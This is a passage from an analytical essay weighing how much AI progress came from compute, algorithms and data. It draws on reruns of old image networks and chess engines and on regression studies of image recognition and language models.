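The algorithms were on average about 18 years old, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross hypothesized that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms for future breakthroughs might already have been published. He deserves some credit for this hypothesis. He suggested that existing algorithms, run on existing hardware, might soon write long creative works and pass standard examinations if trained on the right data. Language models later did both, though they used newer hardware and the transformer, which did not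 exist in 2016.

The averages are weaker evidence than they look because he dated each algorithm from an early ancestor, often calling the system's own method a "variant" of it, but dated each dataset from a recent version. GoogLeNet's algorithm is 25 years old if dated from the first convolutional network of this kind, but only two years old, and younger than ImageNet, if dated from AlexNet. Watson's documents came largely from Wikipedia and similar collections, which had existed for years before the update he counted.

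The average age would probably be low even if datasets had no influence on timing. Suppose that researchers in each field release a new dataset every five years, and that breakthroughs happen at random moments for unrelated reasons. The newest dataset will then be two and a half years old on average, close to the 2.7 years in the table. The average age of hardware would be even lower, since researchers usually run their systems on recent machines, so by the same reasoning one could conclude that hardware was the limiting factor in all six cases.

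Some of the datasets are also doubtful examples. Deep Blue relied mainly on fast search and hand-built features, so the collection of grandmaster games is an odd choice for its key ingredient. The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of playable games, and DeepMind's program produced its own examples by playing them, which took computation. Wissner-Gross also began with successes, so he left out the datasets that no breakthrough followed. A fairer test would be to list important datasets as they appeared and measure the time until an advance followed each one. AlphaGo Zero, which came a year after his essay, would be hard for him to explain because it used no human games.

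### New sources of data

Jack Morris updated the argument for language models in 2025. His essay, which appeared as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, reduces recent AI to four breakthroughs and ties each to a kind of data that nobody had used at scale before:

- Deep networks made use of ImageNet.
- Transformers made use of the text of the internet.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, made use of human judgements.
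- Reasoning models made use of verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

Morris argued that the underlying methods existed by the 1990s, and that other designs would probably have produced the same results. Without transformers, he thought, researchers might have settled for LSTMs or something else. He described a team that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. From this he inferred that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it.

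Two designs with equal scores are weak evidence for such a limit, since both might be far below it. Error on ImageNet fell by two thirds after AlexNet with the data unchanged, which contradicts the practical version of the claim. LSTMs are also not an obvious substitute for transformers, since they fell behind them in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. And if ideas hardly matter, it seems odd that matching an existing design took a year of work and hundreds of adjustments.

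His wording gives methods a larger role than his title does. He wrote that transformers "unlocked" the internet, but most of its text had been there for years before the breakthrough, so either the method or the computing power was missing. The same is true of video, his main candidate for the next source of data. He expected Google to train on YouTube once models became efficient enough or computers powerful enough, so the date depends on one of the two factors he played down.

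In an online discussion of the essay *There are no new ideas in AI only new datasets*, one reader raised a different objection, citing experiments by the programmer John Carmack in which a system trained to play some video games well did worse on new ones than if it had never been trained. If skills transfer this badly, each new dataset adds only another narrow skill. Another reader replied that Carmack was not using suitable models or the best available ones. Forum comments can't settle the question, but Morris's argument does assume that abilities learned from one source of data will carry over to problems outside it.

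### Better data, less text and data made by computers

Most of these arguments concern the quantity of data, but its content also matters. Banko and Brill tested this on the grammar task by training ten classifiers on different random samples of a million labelled words and running them on unlabelled text. They then labelled new examples, half chosen at random and half from the cases on which the classifiers disagreed most. This gave higher accuracy than labelling the same number of randomly chosen examples, and choosing from a pool of 100 million words worked better than choosing from 5 million. Selecting the examples took extra compute, because the classifiers had to process the pool.

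The photograph experiments also suggest that data quality can matter more than quantity at similar compute. The network that Sun and colleagues trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images scored 34.5 on object location after 5 million steps, while their network trained on 30 million automatically labelled images scored 31.9 after about 3.75 million. The first network had a third more training and better-tuned settings as well as more careful labels, so the labels can't explain the whole gap. Still, 25 times as many images did not make up for those advantages. A forecast based on either the number of examples or training compute would not capture such differences.

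Human text may limit language models before computation does. Morris thought developers were running out "pretty quickly", but gave no date. The date depends on how much usable text exists and how fast developers need more. Under Hoffmann's rule, if compute grows fivefold each year, the text needed grows by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, and a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens. If the usable supply were 100 trillion tokens, training runs would exhaust it about one year later, and if it were 1,000 trillion, about four years later. A tenfold error in the estimated supply therefore moves the date by less than three years.

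Training small models on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends brings that limit closer, but reaching it would not stop progress at once. Developers can reuse the same text, as Sun and colleagues reused ImageNet's images, though with diminishing benefit. They can also have models write new training data, which makes data and compute harder to separate because producing the data takes compute.

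Training on each extra token of text takes about 6 operations per parameter. With synthetic data, a program must also write the token, which takes about 2 more if the program is a model of the same size, for a total of 8. If a verifier rejects nine answers out of ten, each accepted token takes 20 operations per parameter to write and 6 to train on, more than four times the computation needed for existing text, not counting the verifier's own work. A developer with a reliable check can therefore use compute to produce data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, with the rules of the game deciding who had won. For the same reason, Morris's verifiers are closer to a way of using computation than to a dataset.

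Trading computation for data works much less well without a reliable check. Banko and Brill also let their ten classifiers label new text and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy on choosing between "then" and "than" started at 96.2% with a million correctly labelled words. It rose to 97.2% when the classifiers labelled examples from 100 million more words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. When Banko and Brill kept every label, accuracy at 500 million words was only 76.0%. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. Agreement was a poor substitute for correct labels because the classifiers shared the same mistakes, and more computation multiplied them. For abilities that nobody can check easily, such as judging whether a long-term plan was wise, data may remain a separate limit that hardware trends don't measure.

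## Old programs on new hardware and new methods on old tasks

The experiments on scale and data mostly compared methods from the same few years. A rerun compares different periods by changing either the program or the machine and keeping the other fixed. Running an old program on a new machine shows what faster hardware alone would have achieved, and running a new program on an old machine shows what better methods alone would have achieved. A researcher can also fix a level of performance and measure how many times more computation the old method needs to reach it than the new one. This factor is called the new method's compute-equivalent gain. Reruns are the most direct test of the share claim, that compute accounts for most of the progress.

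### AlexNet's accuracy for less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used a fixed target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level their copy of AlexNet reached. They compared AlexNet with 15 later image networks, mostly by training public versions of them on the ImageNet contest's photographs, and recorded how many passes through the photographs each needed to reach that accuracy.

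Every network trained on the same images, so only the number of passes and the operations per image affect the comparison. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion multiply-add pairs per image, while EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion:

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44.

The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made the training 11 times cheaper. The table shows the networks that set a new efficiency record.

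| Network | Year | Passes needed | Multiply-add pairs per image | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 billion | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 billion | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 44-fold |

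The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its builders had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also kept AlexNet's original learning-rate schedule but gave the later networks a smoother one, which often made them two to four times more efficient on this test. But nobody had designed the later networks to reach such a low accuracy quickly, and tuning them for it could only have increased the gain.

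A larger problem is that measuring the compute needed to reach an old accuracy target misses much of what newer methods can do. With full training, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for AlexNet. Its progress looks modest on this test because it needed a little under half of AlexNet's compute to match AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 reached 86.8%, but it counts as a step backwards because it needed about 40% more compute than AlexNet to get to 79.1%.

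Hernandez and Brown argued that most algorithmic progress probably happens before a system first reaches a new level, when better methods reduce the computation needed from an impossible amount to a feasible one. They guessed that scaling up DeepMind's Atari program until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody can run that experiment, so their method leaves such gains out. The method also starts with AlexNet, so it can't show whether ideas or hardware produced the 2012 breakthrough.

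### Translation, games and effective compute

Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate at a higher target. The compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months. Progress outside image recognition looked faster:

| Task | Older and newer system | Saving | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq and the transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
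| English–French translation | Google's GNMT and the transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8-fold | about 1 year |
| The video game Dota 2 | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5-fold | 2 months |

For translation, they estimated that Seq2Seq had taken 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The basic transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ in total and matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through its training, which gives

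4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61.

The game results are weaker evidence of a trend because each compares two systems from one laboratory over a short period. The original Dota program also had to adapt to changes in the game about every two weeks during ten months of training, while the rerun trained only on the final version. All of these tasks had attracted heavy investment and were known to have seen a lot of progress. Hernandez and Brown did not know whether the same rates would hold for other tasks, though Ajeya Cotra later used their result to help set the rate of algorithmic progress in her forecast.

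They combined better methods with bigger training runs in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Between 2012 and 2018 the largest runs grew 300,000-fold and the efficiency gain on the AlexNet test was 25-fold:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million.

That is 18.2 doublings from compute and 4.6 from algorithms, so algorithms supplied about a fifth of the doublings. Algorithms outpaced Moore's law but still supplied a small share because most of the 300,000-fold growth in compute came from higher spending and from using more chips at once, not from cheaper hardware. The estimate of a fifth is probably too low, since Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities might represent another hundredfold gain or more. Including a hundredfold gain would raise the share of algorithms to almost two fifths.

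### A 1989 network with modern methods

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, saw little new in AlexNet. In a 2013 email, he described its method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)" and credited its success to a very efficient program for graphics cards. A later rerun of one of his own early networks gives some idea of how much such tricks help.

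In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from zip codes. Training used 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, and 23 passes through them took three days on a Sun workstation. In *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022) rebuilt the network from the published description and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from the MNIST collection to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with about 100 for the original.

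Karpathy then added newer methods one after another, keeping the number of training images and the basic size of the network fixed. Afterwards he tried a larger training set.

| Version | Passes | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 23 | 82 |
| with a newer formula for the training error | 23 | 87 |
| and the AdamW algorithm for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| and copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
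| and dropout with rectified linear units | 80 | 32 |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 images | 100 | 54 |
| all the newer methods with 50,000 images | not reported | 24 |

The newer methods removed about 60% of the errors. The change from 82 to 87 is small enough to be due to chance, but the later improvements are much larger. Training for 80 passes would have taken the Sun 10 to 12 days, so a 1989 laboratory could have trained the better network if it had known how to build it.

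Faster hardware alone would have achieved little here, since Karpathy found that giving the original network more passes through the data did not help much. Using more data with the old methods removed about a third of the errors, but it also needed more computation. Passing 50,000 images through the network 100 times is 30 times as much training as in 1989, or about three months on the Sun.

This counts against the view that researchers in 1989 had nearly everything but computing power, but it is a small test. Karpathy soon ran out of changes that helped, and thought further improvement would probably need a larger network and therefore a faster computer. Several important later inventions, such as residual connections, are useful mainly in networks much bigger than this one. A result on digit recognition also does not show how far modern methods could have got with photographs on a 1989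 machine.

### Grace's six domains

Reruns and similar comparisons had already suggested that software and hardware often contribute about equally to progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) surveyed programs for chess and Go, satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial planning, and machine learning. She estimated that in many of these areas, the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. Hardware would then account for half to two thirds of the combined improvement.

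The best evidence came from mixed integer programming, a method for planning problems such as scheduling, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby ran successive versions of commercial software on the same large set of problems, apparently on the same machine. Hernandez and Brown, describing a later version of his results, report that the software became about 500,000 times faster over some 20 years, compared with a factor of about 1,500 from Moore's law. Bixby headed a company that sold such software and had a reason to show rapid progress. However, he stopped any calculation that ran for more than 30,000 seconds and recorded that as its time, which made the early versions look faster than they were.

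Most of Grace's other estimates were less direct. For chess, she took the total improvement, estimated how much of it faster computers would explain, and credited the rest to software. This is difficult when hardware and software improve together. In 2008 the Swedish computer-chess rating list moved to faster machines just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, joined it, and the top rating jumped. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump partly to the machines and partly to the program. Grace recommended running historical programs on modern machines, which avoids this problem.

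She also warned that her examples probably overstated typical progress, because people tend to measure and publicise problems on which they are doing well. The claim that algorithms sped up simulations of magnetic materials 10-million-fold between 1970 and 1995, compared with 1,000-fold from hardware, came from a report written to argue for funding such simulations. Her survey contains little about deep learning in particular. She described sharply diminishing gains in accuracy in several areas of machine learning, but AI Impacts later noted that the field had progressed faster since her data ended.

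### Old and new chess engines

Chess suits reruns because old programs still work and their results are easy to compare. Players have Elo ratings, and a 200-point advantage means scoring about 76% of the available points. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. He pointed out that developers design a chess engine for the machines of its time. A new engine on an old machine therefore shows how much the methods have improved at the old engine's own task. An old engine on a new machine has the further disadvantage that nobody designed it to use so much computing power.

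In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the blogger hippke tested a new chess engine, Stockfish 8, at old hardware speeds by limiting how many positions it could examine. Hippke then used published benchmarks to work out which historical processor would have been that fast. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS, the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Better software would have let an ordinary computer play at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue did it with 480 special-purpose chips.

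This undermines Moravec's check on his estimate of the brain's computing power, in which he compared Kasparov with Deep Blue, a machine he rated at 3 million MIPS. Stockfish 8 needed less than 1/40,000 of that speed, so by the same reasoning Kasparov was using less than a millionth of his brain. The two MIPS scales may differ somewhat, but not by enough to make the check valid. The computation a task needs depends heavily on the program, and Moravec had calibrated his estimate against one that later turned out to be very inefficient.

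For the opposite experiment, hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, chose Rebel 6, from one of the strongest families of chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s. On a rented modern server, Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and managed 18 draws and no wins, which implies a gap of about 941 points. Rebel had been rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on modern hardware. Faster hardware therefore raised Rebel by

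3630 − 941 − 2415 = 274 points,

or 23% of the total difference of 1,215 points. By this calculation software supplied the other 77%.

The answer changes if the software is replaced first. Going from Rebel on the Pentium to Stockfish 8 on the 486 adds about 435 points, or 36% of the total, and later changes add the other 64%. This comparison combines ratings from different lists and uses an older Stockfish on a slower machine, so software's true share is probably higher than 36%. Even without these problems, the two orders could give different splits, because Stockfish makes better use of a fast machine than Rebel does. Some of the improvement requires both the new program and the new machine, so any percentage split arbitrarily credits that part to one of them.

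The relative contributions of software and hardware also depend on the unit of measurement. Rebel needed about 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, while hardware had become about 200 times faster. That is 9.6 doublings from software and 7.6 from hardware, a much more even split than in rating points. Each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points than the last, so a comparison over a long period makes hardware look less important when it is measured in rating points.

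A comparison over eight years gave a similar range. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, and a good desktop processor had become about eight times faster in the meantime. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation closed 189 points of the rating gap between them, which is 50% of the gap as measured by an independent rating list and 30% as measured in games between Stockfish versions only.

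None of these results supports the view that hardware produced nearly all the progress in chess, Sutton's first example. But chess may not be typical of AI. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess programs had improved through a long series of small, specialised tricks, whereas other fields had seen single breakthroughs.

### The cost of finding the better method

A rerun measures the computation needed to use a method but not the computation researchers needed to discover it, which can be large. Since version 12, Stockfish has by default judged positions with a small neural network, so its victories over Rebel benefited from training that would have been unaffordable on any computer of Rebel's time. Christiano wanted to exclude such versions and endgame tables that large computers had worked out in advance.

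Newer chess engines keep their advantage over older ones even without a neural network. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, syzygy (2025) describes a match on identical hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Fruit lost heavily despite having 1,000 times as much computing time. But Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, so fast computers helped improve even its hand-written methods.

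The same problem affects the image networks. EfficientNet's structure came from an automated search, and the 44-fold figure leaves out the compute that search used. LeCun wrote in his email that the AlexNet team in Toronto could train a network in about a week and spent eight months trying out tricks. One machine could complete about 35 full training runs in that time. A machine ten times slower would have completed three or four, although the team could have learned something from smaller networks.

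Karpathy's rerun gives less support to the idea that researchers had to wait for fast computers to find better methods. The 1989 workstation would have taken about four weeks to repeat his successful steps, from the original network to the version with 32 errors. Researchers of the time would also have tried many changes that failed, and nobody knows how many, but a laboratory could have run dozens of such experiments in a year. At that small scale, slow hardware made the search for better methods tedious but did not prevent it.

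Hernandez and Brown considered an experiment to separate the value of modern computers from that of modern knowledge, but judged that it would be very expensive. Someone could recruit able physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern machine learning, give them modern computers and keep recent results from them.

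## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and algorithms

Regressions can cover hundreds of systems, not just the few that researchers have rebuilt for reruns, because they need only each system's published score, date, training compute and amount of training data. Researchers look for the formula that best predicts the scores from the other numbers. If newer systems score higher than older ones trained with the same compute and data, the researchers attribute the difference to better algorithms.

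### Effective compute and the fitted equation

In symbols, the measure that Hernandez and Brown used is

effective compute = C × G(t),

where C is training compute and G(t) is the gain from better methods by time t. If better methods double the value of each operation every eight months, G is 8 after two years, and a run of 10²² FLOP then counts as 8 × 10²² effective FLOP. Some forecasters now use this measure where Moravec used MIPS. Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), relates effective compute to the share of work tasks that AI can do, an approach its developers trace partly to Moravec's 1976 essay.

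The simplest regression that can estimate G is

ln(error) = a − b × ln(C) − c × t.

Here b is the rate at which error falls as compute grows, and c is the rate at which it falls over time when compute stays the same. One year of better methods reduces error as much as multiplying compute by e^(c/b). Systems from the same year that used different amounts of compute determine b, and systems from different years that used similar amounts determine c. If compute grew smoothly over time in every system, the method couldn't separate the two effects, so it depends on systems that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date.

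The time term is also a residual, so it includes every improvement over the years that is missing from the formula, such as cleaner training data or more favourable ways of running the test.

### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this approach to a dataset of 124 systems tested on ImageNet. They left out rebuilt versions of older systems, and included at most three systems from any one paper. Their formula for top-1 accuracy multiplies two S-shaped curves, so that a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down:

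accuracy = S(x) × S(y), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

x = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

y = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images).

Compute and the number of images are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 61%, close to the true figure of around 63%.

The ratio 0.159 / 0.154 is about 1.03, so a year of better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^1.03, or about 2.8. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of their data. On average, the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, but the 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 25 months, equivalent to yearly gains of tenfold and 1.4-fold. The time term for data, 0.019, could easily be zero.

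Hernandez and Brown's reruns had given a slower rate, a halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu thought one reason was that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which older methods can reach with modestly more compute. They also suggested that rebuilt networks benefit from newer software libraries, which would hide some of the progress. The second reason is weaker because both studies counted arithmetic operations, and a faster library mostly saves time rather than operations.

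As with chess engines, the shares of hardware and software in the improvement from one system to another depend on which is changed first. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In hippke's chess comparison, software's share was 77% in one order and 36% in the other, so this method would give it about 57%. The table shows some of Erdil and Besiroglu's results for image recognition.

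| Older system | Newer system | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | same data |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | same data |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a very large Vision Transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L, trained on a larger image collection | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Better methods account for about two thirds of the improvement in the first years after the revival, when the importance of compute is supposed to have become clear. Their share is smaller in the later comparisons. The formula assumes the same rate of algorithmic progress every year, so the share can fall only because compute and data grew faster, and the decline doesn't show that invention slowed down. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few early systems to test whether the rate was constant.

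### Language models

For text, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for loss:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt),

where t is the time in years and D counts each token in the training set once. They left out the irreducible loss because their data could not determine it. They gathered results for more than 400 models, and about 231 came with enough information to use. The models dated from 2012 to 2023, and the test texts came from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They tried around 90 versions of the formula, fitting each to all the models but one and checking how well it predicted the one left out.

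The estimates were α = 0.068, β = 0.040, p = 0.004 and q = 0.036. The rate of progress in effective compute is the sum of the rates for parameters and data:

p/α + q/β = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96,

which is a gain of e^0.96, or 2.6-fold, each year. The median from resampling was a doubling every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Almost all of this progress appears as better use of data, whereas progress in image recognition had appeared as better use of compute. The difference may not be real, because neither p nor q reliably differs from zero on its own. In resamples where one was high, the other tended to be low, and their sum was positive about 95% of the time. The overall rate of progress is therefore much better supported than its division between better use of data and better use of compute.

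Ho and colleagues also estimated that switching to the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. That is about a fifth of the algorithmic progress they found, on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide the improvement in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) between compute and algorithms. Algorithms accounted for 41% of the predicted improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 19% between the 2012 network and GPT-3. Their share was 7% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. The researchers summarised the results across all the pairs of models as 60–95% from scaling compute and 5–40% from algorithms.

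"Scaling compute" here includes training on more text. Between the 2012 network and GPT-3, larger models account for 49% of the improvement and additional text for 32%. One could reasonably credit that 32% to data instead, since a developer without the text could not have used the computation in the same way.

### From 22,000-fold to a percentage

Extrapolating their rate, Ho and colleagues calculated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about 22,000 times as much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, restate this as the gain between 2012 and 2023, and set it beside growth in physical compute of seven orders of magnitude. Since 22,000 is about 10^4.3, the share of algorithms is

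4.3 / (4.3 + 7) ≈ 38%,

and the share of compute is 62%. Ho and colleagues themselves put the growth in compute at about a million-fold, or six orders of magnitude, which makes the shares 42% and 58%.

A logarithmic scale is natural because effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the two shares add up to 100%. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in effective compute also lowers the error by the same factor, whether it comes from better algorithms or more physical compute. On a linear scale, the contribution of a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain would depend on how much physical compute it multiplied.

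The uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the choice between six and seven orders of magnitude. Over nine years, one doubling every 14.3 months gives 7.6 doublings, while one every 4.5 months gives 24. With 20 doublings of physical compute, algorithms' share of the total is between 27% and 55%, so algorithms may have contributed slightly more than compute did.

The 38% share for better methods can also sound less important than it is. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000, a training run that cost $50 million in 2023 would have cost about $1.1 trillion with the old methods, so nobody would have done it. The percentage is a share of the growth in effective compute. It doesn't mean that a developer with old methods and new machines would have achieved 62% of today's abilities.

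Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of compute's 62% share. Falling hardware prices, the trend on which Moravec based his dates, therefore account for about 15% of the growth in effective compute.

Another reason for caution about the 22,000-fold figure is that it comes from compounding a yearly rate over nine years. Ho and colleagues pointed out that no pair of models in their data shows a saving that large, or even a 10,000-fold one. Early researchers could not afford huge models, so nobody knows how well 2014 methods would have worked at 2023 scale.

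### Five fields without a term for algorithms

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attributed a larger role to compute in most of the fields they studied. They fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power and reported how well it fitted (R²).

| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | R² |
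|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | temperature error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | success rate of exploratory wells up 43 percentage points | 85% |

Some of the data are sparse. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable figures for computing power in only five. For oil, they planned to study four companies but kept only BP, dropping two that had too few data points and Chevron because they distrusted its figures. Drilling also gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, so the researchers removed the time trend first, and the 85% applies only to the variation that remained.

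The bigger problem is that the formula has no term for algorithms. Suppose a program gains 100 points from each tenfold increase in compute and another 10 points every year from better methods, and compute grows steadily by a factor of ten per decade. Over a decade, compute and methods contribute 100 points each. But a line fitted to compute alone would show a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase, with an R² of 100%, because compute and methods improved together. R² measures only how closely performance followed compute, so it would be 100% even though compute caused half the improvement.

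Thompson and colleagues estimated that chess programs gain 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. They also found that the programs improved by 37.6 points a year while computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. In hippke's experiments, which changed a program's speed without changing its code, the gains were smaller. Rebel gained 274 points from hardware 200 times faster, or about 119 per tenfold increase, and Stockfish 3 gained about 209 per tenfold increase. Using hippke's figures, compute would explain between 17 and 29 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or roughly 45 to 80% of the progress. That is still a large share, but it leaves much more for software than the 12% that an R² of 88% might suggest. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in positions examined per second, which faster code can also increase.

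Thompson and colleagues gave two reasons to think that computing power caused the improvements. Engineers in these fields test its value directly; weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Organisations also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines didn't help. These are good reasons to believe that compute improves performance, but they don't show how much of the past improvement it produced. In their conclusion, they attribute the contribution to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so a high share for compute could include a large contribution from new ideas.

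### Whitfill's objection

Adding a time term doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers in the same year can differ in the quality of their methods. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that a developer may decide how much compute or data to use after seeing how good its methods are. This biases the estimated value of scale, and therefore the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

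The bias could go in either direction. If the developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, a regression attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the data, so it overestimates the value of scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. But developers with better methods may need less data to release a leading model, and so may use less. Larger datasets would then tend to go with worse methods, and the regression would underestimate the value of scale and overestimate algorithmic progress.

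Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study. With a true rate of 45% a year, the regression gave 16.5% when dataset size and the quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ, but the error could be large.

As evidence on the direction, Whitfill compared exponents. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04 from published systems. Dividing the time term by an exponent nine times too small would make the estimated rate of progress nine times too high. Whitfill called this very much a first-pass argument. Because the correction applies to a yearly growth rate, taking it literally would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to the ninth root of that, or about threefold,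 and the share of algorithms from 38% to about 6%.

A threefold gain over a decade is hard to reconcile with the transformer's 61-fold reduction in compute relative to a translation system only three years older, even allowing for differences between the tasks.

The missing irreducible loss could instead explain much of the gap between the exponents. Hoffmann's formula applies the exponent only to the loss above this floor, while the formula for published systems applies it to the whole loss. The same improvement is a smaller proportion of the whole loss, so leaving out the floor makes the exponent smaller. But it should shrink the time term by a similar proportion, and the rate of progress is the ratio of the two, so the rate would hardly change. Ho and colleagues preferred to explain the gap by the range of model sizes in their data. They gave the missing floor little weight because adding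 one to their formula left the exponents about the same, but their fit put the floor at almost exactly zero, so it barely tested the explanation.

Whitfill is right that published results alone can't settle how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms. He recommended running experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute developers had without affecting their methods.

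### Why the rates differ so much

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less compute. Estimates of it vary even when researchers use the same data, because they can choose different results to measure and count different things as inputs.

| Estimate | What it measures | Time for the gain to double | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | reaching AlexNet's accuracy, in reruns | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
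| Erdil and Besiroglu | average over published image systems | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | average over published language models | 8.4 months | 2.7-fold |
| The same, counting repeated passes through the text | as above, using fewer models | 3.5 months | 11-fold |
| The same study, direct comparison | matching Megatron-LM, a 2019 language model | 14.9 months | 1.7-fold |
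| The same study, direct comparison | matching GPT-2 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |

The fourth row shows how much a technical decision can change the estimate. Counting every token a model processed, including repeats, instead of the size of the training set raised the median rate to 11-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also had to drop about 90 models with no reported number of passes through the data, and the interval for the doubling time widened to between 1.4 and 21 months. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass for each, the doubling time returned to about nine months.

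The accuracy target matters even more. In the image-recognition formula, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every three weeks. An old method may need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a very high score, so any new method that reaches it appears to reduce the compute needed enormously. Measuring how quickly developers catch up with a recent record therefore tends to show much faster progress than measuring how little compute they need to repeat an old result.

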